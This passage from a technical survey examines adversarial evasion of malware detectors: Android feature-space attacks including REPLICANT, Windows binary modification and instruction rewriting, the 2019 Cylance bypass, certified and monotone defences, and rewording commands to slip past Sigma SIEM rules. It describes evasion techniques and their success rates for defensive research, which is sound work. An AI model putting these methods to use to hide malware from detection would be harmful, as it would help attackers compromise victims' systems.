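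If an altered app gets past the detector, its vector has a benign score. The difference between this vector and the original one, side effects included, is a permitted change. So if no permitted change to the vector gives a benign score, no permitted change to the app can get past the detector.

The condition becomes sufficient if the attacker can also produce every permitted vector exactly:

$$\text{for every } \delta \in \Omega, \text{ there is a valid } T \text{ with } \phi(T(z)) = x + \delta.$$

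$T$ is valid here if it meets all four constraints. Changes to digital images come close to this, because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but changes to software rarely do. Some feature vector usually has a benign score, so the necessary condition holds, but adding one feature to a program tends to add others, and removing one may break the program.

In the three-feature example, $(1, 1, 0)$ meets the necessary condition. If all the code available for the settings screen contains the server's address, the attacker cannot produce that vector and the attack fails. If another benign app has a settings screen without the address, the attack succeeds, even if she cannot produce many other permitted vectors. Most software is in this intermediate position, where an attack may or may not exist and the attacker has to search for it. If she can set some features independently, she can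 restrict the search to those.

The two theorems imply that a proof that no permitted vector gets a benign score rules out every real attack that uses the same changes, but finding a permitted vector with a benign score shows only that a real attack might exist.

### Attacking DREBIN and its hardened version

The experiment targeted DREBIN, an Android malware detector that records whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses, components and text strings. A linear support vector machine combines these yes-or-no features into a score. The hardened version, Sec-SVM, limits the size of each weight, so an attacker has to change many more features instead of a few heavily weighted ones.

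Pierazzi and co-authors collected 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They labeled an app malicious if at least four products on VirusTotal flagged it and benign if none did, and discarded apps flagged by one to three. They trained the detector on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The attacker knew everything about the detector, including its weights, and altered malicious apps by adding code taken from benign ones.

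The test data contained 5,952 malicious apps. DREBIN detected 5,330 of them, and Sec-SVM, its hardened version, detected 4,108. The detected apps became the seeds. Before any attack, Sec-SVM already missed 31% of the malware, compared with 10% for DREBIN.

The researchers stopped the low-confidence attack as soon as the app's score fell below the threshold, but continued the high-confidence attack until the score was well inside the range of ordinary benign apps.

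| Detector and attack | Seeds | Apps altered without a software error | Undetected, of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN, high confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The reported success rate is 100% because it leaves out apps on which the software for combining code failed. Pierazzi and co-authors treat these failures as bugs in a research tool, unrelated to whether the attack is possible in principle. The evasion rate is lower, between 73.3% and 89.5%, because it is a share of all detected seeds, including those failures. The failures were more common when the attack had to add more code. Sec-SVM may therefore have made the attack less reliable in practice, even though it did not stop the attack on any app that the software could alter.

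Evading Sec-SVM took more than 50 feature changes on average, out of the 10,000 features kept after feature selection. In an earlier attack on DREBIN by Yang and co-authors, apps tended to break after about ten modifications. But the number of changed features can overstate the attacker's work, because one piece of added code may add many features. Apps altered to evade Sec-SVM had general statistics similar to those of apps altered to evade DREBIN, and most fell within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. The researchers concluded that counting changed features overestimates how much protection Sec-SVM provides.

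Adding the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes. An attacker could therefore produce disguised apps in large numbers, though in the experiment she had full knowledge of the detector.

### How the researchers checked the altered apps

To preserve the malicious behaviour, the researchers only added code and designed it never to run. They then installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, which imitates a phone in software. They call this a smoke test, a quick check for serious damage that does not cover everything an app can do.

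The emulator test alone would be weak evidence of equivalence, because it checks only that an app installs and starts. A calculator and a password stealer would both pass, so a relation based on this test would treat most working apps as equivalent, harmful or harmless. The argument for equivalence therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the added code never runs. That claim is convincing if the software altered the app correctly, but the test would have missed an error that disabled only the malicious part.

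The framework defines plausibility by manual tests, but here the researchers inferred it from the origin of the code. Each piece of code came from a real app and included the surrounding code it needed, so it should look less artificial than isolated instructions with no purpose. They did not ask analysts to tell altered apps from ordinary ones.

Pierazzi and co-authors describe their attack as the first to show that realistic adversarial apps are possible at scale. *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues that producing altered apps that both build reliably and keep working was still an open challenge, and claims to be the first to do this effectively at scale. Its method changes particular permissions, web addresses and calls to Android functions more precisely, which is meant to avoid failed builds and limit side effects. The claims differ partly because Pierazzi and co-authors excluded failed builds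 when they calculated their success rate, whereas *DroidBreaker* treats reliable building as part of the problem.

### The revised framework and the value of retraining

The abstract of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* replaces the constraint of robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts". The earlier version already criticised attacks that leave recognisable traces, such as useless calls to system functions. The new name seems to shift the emphasis from whether a change survives cleaning to whether it leaves a trace that a defender could look for. A change can survive an ordinary cleaning tool but still leave a trace that an analyst recognises as typical of the attack.

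The revised experiment uses about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 instead of about 170,000 from 2017 and 2018. The attack still evades both the standard detector and the hardened one, and takes a few minutes per app on average. The revision also adds a study of adversarial training as a defence.

Other Android studies give mixed evidence for this defence. In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) found that retraining on altered feature vectors helped little or not at all against attacks with real apps, while retraining on one attack with real apps sometimes helped against others. But in the PDF experiments, retraining on altered feature vectors gave good protection, especially when the defender kept the conserved features fixed. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) reports that training on examples an attacker could actually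 build helps only under some conditions, and that the detector's architecture and the structure of its features also matter. The studies used different detectors and features, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### REPLICANT and learned attack policies

The attack on DREBIN computes a separate set of additions for each app. The *REPLICANT* attack (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) instead learns a general policy, a rule that uses the app's current features to choose the next step. At each step, the policy either adds another piece of benign code or submits the app to the detector. The detector returns only "malicious" or "benign", as in Dang and colleagues' PDF experiments.

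The policy learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task and adjusts its choices to earn more points. The training uses a surrogate detector that the attacker has trained on different data from the target's. The policy loses one point for each addition and each detection, and gains a large reward $H$ for success. If $H$ were 100, an attack that made six additions and was detected once before succeeding would earn $100 - 6 - 1 = 93$ points. The penalties favour attacks with few additions and few queries.

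McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They combined seven kinds of detector, three feature sets and two training periods, which gave 42 surrogates and 42 targets, or 1,764 pairs. The seeds were malicious apps that every detector with the same feature set had caught. Most were from the year after the target's training data. Each attack could submit at most 20 versions of an app.

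They gave every attack the same pieces of benign code, so differences in the results reflect how well each attack chose among them. "Matched" in the table means that the surrogate and the target used the same kind of detector and the same features.

| Attack | Success, matched | Average queries, matched | Success, all pairs | Average queries, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 3.6 | 78.8% | 7.4 |
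| Pierazzi and co-authors' attack | 77.7% | 6.5 | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 9.9 | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 10.6 | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 10.0 | 59.4% | 10.4 |

EvadeDroid and AdvDroidZero are earlier attacks that normally use the target's confidence scores. In this experiment they had to use the surrogate's scores instead, and over all pairs they did about as well as choosing changes at random. Much of the danger comes from the changes available to the attacker. With a good supply of benign code and 20 attempts, an attacker choosing at random could evade detection for 59.4% of seeds, and the learned policy added another 19.4 percentage points.

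The policy also transferred better than finished apps. When McFadden and colleagues sent apps that had evaded the surrogate directly to the target, 43.3% evaded it too. Using the policy against the target raised this to 78.8%, because the policy could add more code after each rejection. Part of the gain comes from having up to 20 attempts instead of one, though on average the policy overtook the finished apps within three queries. Even when the surrogate differed from the target in architecture, features and training period, the policy succeeded on 73.0% of seeds.

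The seeds exclude a large amount of malware that the detectors missed without any attack. McFadden and colleagues report a misclassification rate of 63.8% for malware from 2022. When they raised the number of VirusTotal products that had to flag an app before it was labelled malicious from two to four, this rate fell to 46.9%, but REPLICANT's success rate rose to 94.1%. The stricter labels made malware easier to detect but gave the attacker better surrogates. A higher evasion rate therefore does not necessarily mean that more malware gets through overall.

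McFadden and colleagues evaluated the variants as feature vectors, using the known effect of each piece of code. They assumed that adding only benign code preserves the malware's behaviour and that every combination corresponds to a working app. Both assumptions are plausible, since the code comes from earlier attacks on real apps, but the reported rates do not account for failed builds. In the experiment on DREBIN, builds failed in between 10.5% and 26.7% of attempts. Even if the rates were lower for working apps, the ranking of the attacks would not necessarily change, because they all used the same code.

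### How far retraining hardened the detectors

To test REPLICANT as a defence, McFadden and colleagues trained a policy against a detector, added the undetected variants to the detector's training data and retrained the detector. They repeated this for 15 rounds with a new policy each time, and did the same with Pierazzi and co-authors' attack. The attackers in these tests could see the detector's scores and had no query limit. The table shows average attack success rates over the seven detectors, so lower is better for the defender.

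| Variants used for retraining | REPLICANT's success | Pierazzi and co-authors' attack |
|---|---|---|
| From REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| From Pierazzi and co-authors' attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, retraining on REPLICANT's variants protected better against both attacks than retraining on the older attack's variants. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to their greater variety. The older attack tends to choose the same few additions, while REPLICANT's policy tries many combinations as it learns, and the researchers kept the undetected variants from the whole learning process. Results varied widely between detectors. After retraining on REPLICANT's variants, the random forest, a detector made of many decision trees, missed 3.7% of the older attack's seeds, but one neural network missed 51.2%.

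The added protection made the detectors less accurate on ordinary apps at first. In the first month of testing, it lowered the average F1-score from 80.4% to 74.8%, and Sec-SVM's from 78.7% to 60.8%. Over three years, it raised the average slightly, from 26.7% to 29.5%, perhaps because the variants helped some detectors recognize later malware.

The protection also depended on the defender knowing which changes the attacker could make. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hid half of the pieces of code from the defender. After retraining, REPLICANT succeeded on 8.7% of seeds when the attacker used only the defender's half, and on 91.3% when she could use all the pieces. The detector had become nearly constant over the part of each equivalence class that the defender had explored, but many undetected variants remained in the rest.

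Malware and benign apps also change over time, so McFadden and colleagues combined retraining on variants with monthly training on 400 newly labelled apps. The attackers kept the policies learned at the start. The table gives averages over three years.

| Defence | F1-score on ordinary apps | Attack success, policy trained with scores | Attack success, policy trained with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
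| None | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Retraining on variants at the start | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Retraining at the start, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Retraining at the start, then monthly updates with new variants | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary monthly updates to the detector hardly weakened REPLICANT's attack, whereas elShehaby and Matrawy found that daily retraining did weaken an attack that reused network records. REPLICANT's policy chooses additions for each app and can keep making them if the detector rejects the app.

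Monthly updates with new variants left the detector almost as accurate as ordinary updates did and kept the attack's success rate below 1%. But these figures apply to attackers who never retrain. An attacker who trained a new policy against the updated detector, or found new code to add, might do considerably better.

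## Windows malware and the set of permitted changes

Pierazzi and co-authors started their altered apps in an emulator, but the main reason to believe the apps still worked was that the added code never ran. Researchers who attack Windows malware detectors often rely on this kind of argument alone. They list changes that should preserve any program's behaviour and count whatever those changes produce as equivalent to the original. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial EXEmples*, write a change as a function $h$, which takes a program $z$ and some settings $t$, such as the bytes to add, and returns a working program that behaves the same:

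$$h(z, t) \sim z \quad \text{for every permitted } t.$$

The modified program is equivalent to the original by construction, so the attacker can search for the settings that give the lowest score without using a sandbox. This saves most of the time that Xu and colleagues' PDF attack took.

The drawback is that a single mistake about a change can affect every file made with it. Demetrio and colleagues describe an earlier attack that altered, among other things, the point where a program starts running. If Windows loaded the altered program at an unexpected address, the program could fail to find its original code and crash. The attack had no sandbox check, so it could count a broken file as a success.

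### Content the loader ignores

When someone opens a Windows program, a part of the operating system called the loader reads the file's headers, copies its code and data into memory and starts the program. The loader ignores much of what the file contains. For example, every program begins with a header for DOS, a predecessor of Windows, but modern systems need only two values from it. Files also have unused gaps between their sections, and an attacker can add data after the last section.

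Programs also list the system functions they need, called imports. An attacker can add imports that the program never uses, but removing one it uses would break the program.

Demetrio and colleagues tried several such changes on 104 malicious files. They set each detector's threshold to flag 0.1% of benign files and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The table shows the share of malicious files that two neural networks still caught. Both networks read a file's raw bytes instead of features chosen by experts.

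| Detector | Data added at the end | DOS header enlarged | Space added before the first section |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 38% | 7% | 55% |
| Deeper network, reads only the first 100 KB | 83% | 11% | 3% |

Adding data at the end did little against the deeper network because the data often fell outside the part of the file it takes as input. The other two changes move the file's real contents, and Demetrio and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to rely on their old positions. MalConv's 55% is misleading because the model's score barely responded to the added bytes, so the gradient gave the attack no direction, as with the neural networks in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment. A search that didn't use gradients got past MalConv with the same change.

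These figures are detection rates under attack, not evasion rates. Demetrio and colleagues used a virtual machine to develop and check the kinds of change, but did not run every altered file.

A detector based on decision trees and more than 2,000 expert-designed features was much harder to evade than the neural networks. It caught at least 94% of the files altered to evade them. Only one of the attacks aimed directly at it worked, and that attack added content from benign programs.

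### Rewriting the instructions

Before classifying a file, a defender can blank out the parts that contain no instructions, which removes much of this added content. Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021), in *Malware Makeover*, therefore changed code that runs. They replaced instructions with equivalent ones, such as adding −4 instead of subtracting 4, and reordered instructions that do not depend on each other. They also moved pieces of code elsewhere in the file and filled the gaps with instructions that have no overall effect.

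They attacked three neural networks, including MalConv, with 100 malicious files for each and ten attempts per file. Moving code, with file growth limited to 5%, got every file past two of the networks in at least one attempt, and all but one file past the third. Making the same kinds of change at random got at most four files past any network. Evasion here depended mainly on the guided search, whereas in McFadden and colleagues' Android experiments random choices alone evaded detection for more than half the seeds.

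An attacker who saw only the networks' scores succeeded on 95%, 92% and 59% of files.

Lucas and colleagues also submitted altered files to the 68 commercial products then on VirusTotal. A median of 55 products had detected each original. Random changes reduced the median to 43, presumably because some products relied on fragile signatures, and the guided attacks reduced it to between 33 and 36. One well-known product, whose vendor advertised machine learning, missed 85% of the files from one version of the attack. That figure is an evasion rate only if the product had detected all the originals. The files and products are several years old, so the figures do not describe current antivirus software.

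The evidence that the changes preserved behaviour is better than for many attacks of this kind. The researchers altered ten benign programs and checked by hand that they worked, and ran the tests for a stress-testing tool they had altered. They also ran ten malicious programs in a sandbox before and after the changes, and found that the programs tried to reach the same network hosts, files and system settings. However, the researchers had to fix significant bugs in the rewriting software they started from, including faulty checks on the order in which instructions read and write memory. These checks matter because reordering instructions is safe only if the software correctly identifies which ones are independent.

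### The Cylance bypass of 2019

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that they could get malware past Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that they succeeded with all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 that they tested and close to 90% of a sample of 384.

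Independent bodies also issued warnings about the flaw. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, stated in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that simple changes let most known malicious files evade product versions from before 21 July. The day after that notice, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), directing users to the vendor's fix.

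The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance (2019), confirmed the problem but disputed the finders' claim that the technique was a universal bypass. It said the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Both accounts could be partly right, because a file that evades one component does not necessarily evade the whole detection pipeline. The finders' figures alone do not show how many of the 384 attacks would have succeeded on a customer's computer.

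### Why a limit on size fits badly

Many defences against adversarial examples assume that the attacker can make only small changes. This makes sense for a bank's logo in a phishing message, which has to look genuine to the recipient. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program in this way. Limiting the size of changes to a program has the same faults as the definition based on small perturbations, because it excludes large changes that preserve the harm and includes small ones that remove it.

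The size of a change also depends on how it is measured. If an attacker inserts one byte near the beginning of a file, every later byte moves one place, so a position-by-position comparison shows differences almost everywhere. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one file into the other, so here it is one.

### What an edit-distance certificate guarantees

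A robustness certificate guarantees that a detector classifies every input in some neighbourhood the same way. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed one for neighbourhoods defined by edit distance. Their detector makes many shortened copies of a file by deleting each byte at random with probability $p$, then classifies each copy with a neural network. In the simplest version, the file gets the label that most of its copies receive.

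Let $\mu$ be the probability that the network labels a shortened copy malicious. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes of the file. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and nothing of the change remains. The attack can affect only the other copies, so the new probability $\mu'$ satisfies

$$\mu' \ge \mu - (1 - p^r).$$

If the right-hand side is still above one half, the file remains detected. Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for insertions and deletions.

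In their preferred setting, $p$ is 99.5%, so $p^r$ is about 53% for 128 edits. If the network labels every shortened copy of the original as malicious, it will also label as malicious at least 53% of the shortened copies of any file within 128 edits of the original. At this setting, a majority vote can certify a distance of at most 138 bytes, because $p^r$ falls below one half beyond that. In practice, the detector classifies a sample of about a thousand copies per file, so the guarantee holds with high probability but not with certainty.

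On one of the two datasets, the detector classified 91% of test files correctly with a guarantee of at least 128 bytes. Its ordinary accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the unprotected network. On the other dataset, its accuracy was 92.1%, compared with 98.9% for the unprotected network, and the median guarantee was only 22 bytes.

The guarantee covers every change within the certified distance, including combinations nobody has thought of. But the median certified distance in the first dataset was only about 0.06% of the file's size. An attack that makes a file 5% larger changes it by roughly 90 times that distance. Lowering the threshold for the malicious class raised the median for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, which is still tiny for a program.

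Huang and colleagues consider edit distance a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort, since many attacks make small edits one after another. This is plausible for those attacks, but much less so when one automatic step can add thousands of bytes. They tested six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four produced files well outside the certified distance. Their detector still resisted four of the six attacks better than the unprotected network did, and it cut the success rate of Lucas and colleagues' code-moving attack by 20 percentage points. The certificate does not explain these improvements, so they do not guarantee resistance to a stronger attack.

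A certificate also does not guarantee that the detector's answer is right. If the detector misses a malicious file and certifies that answer for up to 100 byte edits, it also misses every version of the file within that limit.

### Changes with no way back

Gimenez and colleagues replace the limit on size with a list of permitted changes, $M$, which the attacker may use any number of times. They write $P \preceq_M P'$ if some sequence of these changes turns program $P$ into $P'$. This relation is a preorder because every program can be reached from itself by changing nothing, and if $P$ leads to $P'$ and $P'$ to $P''$, then $P$ leads to $P''$. Unlike equivalence, it need not hold in both directions. For example, an attacker who can add imports but not remove them can turn $P$ into a version with more imports, but cannot turn that version back into $P$.

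Let $\phi$ be the feature extraction, $f$ the classifier's score and $\tau$ the threshold. A detector is robust if

$$P \preceq_M P' \ \text{ and } \ f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau.$$

Permitted changes may turn an undetected program into a detected one, but they can never do the reverse.

Suppose A is a malicious program, B is A with an unused import added, and C is B with a second unused import added. All three behave the same, and the attacker can only add imports.

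| A | B | C | Same answer for the whole class? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detected | detected | detected | yes | yes |
| missed | missed | missed | yes | yes |
| missed | missed | detected | no | yes |
| detected | missed | detected | no | no |

In the third row, A and B count as evading inputs under the definition that accepts any detected equivalent, because the detector catches C. But an attacker can't remove imports from C, and an attacker who already has A has no reason to disguise it. A robust detector can behave as in the third row but not as in the last, where adding an import to A gets it past the detector. Robustness therefore avoids the problem of the inert marker, as long as the attacker can't remove the marker.

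If the changes can be reversed, as many instruction rewrites can, $P \preceq_M P'$ and $P' \preceq_M P$ both hold. A robust detector must then classify both programs the same way.

Which changes are permitted depends on who the attacker is. Gimenez and colleagues assume the attacker does not have the malware's source code, which is realistic for someone who rents malware from its developer. The developer, however, could remove an import and rewrite the code that needs it. If this change is permitted, C can be turned back into A, and the detector in the third row is no longer robust.

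### Features that can only increase

Gimenez and colleagues show how to build a robust detector. Suppose a permitted change can never lower any feature,

$$P \preceq_M P' \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \phi(P) \le \phi(P'),$$

where the inequality applies to each feature separately. Suppose also that the classifier is monotone, which means that raising a feature never lowers the score. If the detector catches $P$ and the attacker turns it into $P'$, then

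$$f(\phi(P')) \ge f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau,$$

so the detector catches $P'$ too. The first inequality follows because the features did not decrease and the classifier is monotone, and the second because the detector caught $P$. The proof works for any number of changes of any size.

Both conditions matter. A count of imports meets the condition on features if the attacker can only add imports, but a share generally doesn't. Suppose 20 of the 100 characters in a file's readable text are the letter x. If the attacker adds 100 other characters, the count of x stays at 20, but its share falls from 20% to 10%. The classifier must also be monotone all the way from the features to the score. Lucas and colleagues found that an earlier defence, which ruled out negative weights only in a network's last layer, left the network as vulnerable as before. The earlier layers could still turn an addition to the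 file into a decrease later in the network.

A drawback of a monotone classifier is that it cannot treat a high value of any feature as evidence that a program is benign. If benign programs typically have many imports and malware has few, the detector must ignore that pattern. Otherwise an attacker could add imports to make her malware look benign, much as attackers added fonts to PDFs.

### Two interchangeable system calls

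Some changes raise one feature and lower another. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of two system calls, A and B, that can replace each other. If A occurs $a$ times in a program and B occurs $b$ times, replacing one A with B changes the counts from $(a, b)$ to $(a-1, b+1)$. The count of A falls, so the two counts do not meet the condition on features.

The sum of the two counts stays the same when a B call replaces an A call, because $(a-1) + (b+1) = a + b$. Suppose a detector raises an alert at five or more A calls, and a malicious program has five A calls and one B call. Replacing three of the A calls with B calls leaves two A calls and four B calls, so the detector misses the program. A detector that alerts when the two counts add up to at least six catches both versions. It would also flag a benign program with six B calls and no A calls, which the first detector would let through.

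A weighted combination $w_A a + w_B b$ can also serve as the new feature if the attacker's changes never lower it. Replacing A with B changes it by $w_B - w_A$, so we need $w_B \ge w_A$. If the attacker can also replace B with A, we need $w_A \ge w_B$ too, so the weights must be equal and the sum is the only useful combination, apart from a constant factor. If the attacker can also add unused calls, the weights must not be negative.

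The detector loses any information carried by the choice between A and B. A robust detector could not have relied on that information anyway, because the attacker can freely choose either one.

### Does every robust detector have this form?

Gimenez and colleagues also claim the converse, that one can express every robust detector as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. They state it as

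$$f \circ \phi = (f \circ h) \circ (g \circ \phi), \qquad f \circ h \text{ monotone}.$$

Here $g$ converts the features into new ones, and $h$ turns the new features back into an old feature vector with the same score. ($h$ is not the function that altered programs at the start of the section.)

Their proof has a gap because it assumes that a permitted change never lowers a robust detector's score, while the definition of robustness requires only that a detected program stay detected. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and a change lowers a program's score from 0.9 to 0.6, the detector still catches the program, so the change does not violate the definition.

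The equation is still true, but it holds for any detector, robust or not. Let $g$ return the score, and let $h$ return any feature vector with that score. Then $f \circ h$ leaves every score unchanged, so it is monotone. Establishing robustness also requires that permitted changes never lower the new features $g \circ \phi$, but in the example they lower them from 0.9 to 0.6.

The claim can be repaired by using the detector's decision instead of its score. Let

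$$G(P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the detector is robust, no permitted change can take $G$ from 1 to 0. $G$ is therefore a feature that can only increase, and "raise an alert if $G = 1$" is a monotone classifier that gives the same alerts as the original detector. The converse shows that suitable features exist whenever a robust detector does, but it doesn't help anyone find them, because $G$ is just the original detector's output.

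### Learning the features from attacks

ERDALT, a system by Gimenez and colleagues, is designed to learn such features from examples of attacks. For each example, it subtracts the original program's features from the altered program's to get $\delta = \phi(T(P)) - \phi(P)$, where $T$ is the change. With the two system calls, $\delta$ would be $(-1, 1)$. The network's first layer, $L$, computes weighted sums of the features, and training adds a penalty whenever a known $\delta$ lowers one of the sums. A monotone network, $L'$, then turns the sums into a score.

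If there are finitely many possible differences, all known in training, and $L$ never lowers a sum for any of them, the detector is robust. An attack made up of $n$ changes adds $n$ differences to the features, and because $L$ is linear,

$$L(\phi(P')) = L(\phi(P)) + L(\delta_1) + \dots + L(\delta_n) \ge L(\phi(P)).$$

The monotone network then cannot lower the score.

Real examples may not include every difference, and a training penalty does not guarantee that the condition holds exactly, so Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT empirically robust, not certifiably robust. The assumption is also hard to meet for some features. For example, adding 100 characters to a file changes the share of the letter x by an amount that depends on the rest of the file, so the same change can produce many different values of $\delta$.

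The experiment used detectors trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs. It tested them with eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the detector under test had caught. Each defence that learns from attacks was trained on 1,033 altered programs.

The table measures detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random malicious program scores higher than a random benign one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the share of the 200 programs for which every attack failed, so subtracting it from 100% gives the evasion rate. The paper's text defines its robustness figure as the share that evaded detection, but its results make sense only if the figure is the share that resisted. The EMBER features come from a forerunner of the EMBER2024 dataset. Gimenez and colleagues chose the other 40 features by hand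 because their values are hard to lower without the source code.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network alone | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer with an ordinary network | EMBER | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT (linear layer with a monotone network) | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |
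| Random forest | EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest, without features that the example attacks lowered | EMBER | 95.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |

The monotone network did worse than the ordinary one on the EMBER features, many of which an attacker can lower. ERDALT's linear layer corrected this. Compared with the ordinary network, ERDALT reduced the evasion rate from 18% to 4% and detected malware slightly better. It dropped fewer features than the method that discarded every feature an attack had lowered, because it could combine fragile features into more robust ones.

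But the best detectors in the study used decision trees, not neural networks. Gradient-boosted trees, another method that combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 97.5% without protection, 4.5 percentage points above ERDALT. Adversarial training made tree-based detectors about as robust as ERDALT without lowering their AUC. A random forest that discarded the fragile features was more robust than ERDALT and had a higher AUC.

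The monotone network with 40 features is the only detector in the table whose 100% is proven, and the proof applies only to the attacker Gimenez and colleagues assume. The network's AUC of 69.0% would make it nearly useless in practice. The other two 100% results were observed on 200 programs and eight attacks, and a true evasion rate of 1% could easily produce no successful evasions in a sample of that size.

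AUC is also a poor measure of the harm to an operator. It averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag a large share of benign files, whereas antivirus vendors typically work at false-positive rates around 0.1%. At that rate, two detectors with similar AUCs can catch very different shares of malware.

The experiment used attacks from a software library released by Demetrio and colleagues. As they described it in 2021, the library covered changes to headers, added content and added imports, but not Lucas and colleagues' rewriting of instructions. A defender who trained ERDALT only on such attacks would have no examples of rewritten code, so nothing in the training data would lead the linear layer to combine the features that rewriting swaps.

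## Command lines, scripts and source code

The definition of an evading input depends only on a detector's answers, so it also applies to detectors without machine learning. Many companies search their computers' logs with rules that security experts write by hand. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) examined how often an intruder could get past such a rule by wording the same command differently.

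### Rules that search for suspicious commands

A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects records of events, such as logins and program starts, from across a company's network. It compares each event with a set of rules and raises an alert if one matches. Many rules look for a piece of text in the command that started a program.

Suppose a rule looks for the text `/delete`, and a backup program ignores quotation marks in its commands.

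| Command | Contains `/delete`? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `backup.exe /delete old` | yes | alert |
| `backup.exe /"delete" old` | no | no alert |

Both commands delete the same files. If the deletion is harmful, the second command is an evading input and the first is its detected equivalent.

Uetz and colleagues took their rules from Sigma, a public collection that many organisations use. Anyone can download it and test commands against it in private, so an attacker who guesses that her target uses Sigma can learn the rules without querying the target.

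The researchers analysed all 292 rules about program starts on Windows that the collection contained in February 2021. For each rule, they tried to run a command that triggered it, then looked for another command that did exactly the same thing without triggering the rule. They evaded 110 rules (38%) completely. For another 19 (7%), they evaded some but not all of the rule's alternative conditions. They suspected that evasion was possible for 51 more but could not confirm it, because they lacked the software the rule describes or a full analysis would have taken too long.

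The successful changes were simple. The researchers inserted characters that a program ignores, left out unnecessary characters, replaced an option with a synonym, changed the order of options, or wrote a value such as a network address in another notation. Rule authors cannot list every such variation in advance.

Twelve other rules were broken and did not detect the commands they were written for. Unless another rule catches those commands, they are uniform misses, and someone has to correct the broken rule. Sigma's maintainers fixed four of the twelve after hearing from the researchers.

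These figures describe single rules, but an alert from any rule could expose the intruder. Uetz and colleagues checked that a reworded command did not trigger any new rule. As they describe it, this check would not exclude a command that evades one rule but still triggers another that the original also triggered.

### Comparing commands with the rules and with ordinary activity

To catch reworded commands, Uetz and colleagues built AMIDES, a second detector that runs alongside the rules. It is a support vector machine trained on the pieces of text that the rules search for, as malicious examples, and on commands from the company's own logs, as benign examples. If a new command looks more like the malicious examples than the benign ones, AMIDES raises an alert even if no rule matches.

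AMIDES first deletes quotation marks and similar characters, splits the command into words and discards long numbers. It then gives rare words more weight than common ones and ignores word order. Both backup commands become the same four words (backup, exe, delete, old), so AMIDES must produce the same result for both. A traffic normaliser likewise makes two streams identical if they share a standard form. Replacing a word with a synonym still changes the features, and detection then depends on the rest of the command.

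The researchers trained AMIDES on two weeks of logs from an organisation with more than 50,000 users and tested it on the following two weeks. They added 512 evading commands from their analysis of the rules. AMIDES caught 358 of them (70%) and raised no false alarms on 74,431,740 benign events. The other 154 commands got past both the rules and AMIDES.

No false alarms in 74 million events is impressive, but the events were unusually uniform. They came from computers running a remote-controlled browser and related applications, and the full four weeks of logs contained only 266 distinct program names. A network where employees write their own scripts would produce more varied commands.

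The default threshold was also the most sensitive one that gave no false alarms on these data. At a lower threshold, AMIDES could catch 75% of the evasions, but only about one alert in ten would be real. The company would catch 26 more evading commands but would also get roughly 3,500 false alarms in two weeks, or about 250 a day.

With each alert, AMIDES lists the ten rules that the command most resembles. The evaded rule was on this list for 95% of the detected evasions and at the top for 63%. A defender who finds an evading input often has no detected version to compare it with, and can use the list to decide where to look for one.

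Uetz and colleagues wrote the 512 commands to evade the rules, not to evade AMIDES. An attacker who knew about AMIDES could try to evade it by adding words common in the company's ordinary commands. The researchers think this would be difficult in practice because an intruder has only one chance to avoid detection, but they did not test such an attack.

### Malicious scripts and their rewritten versions

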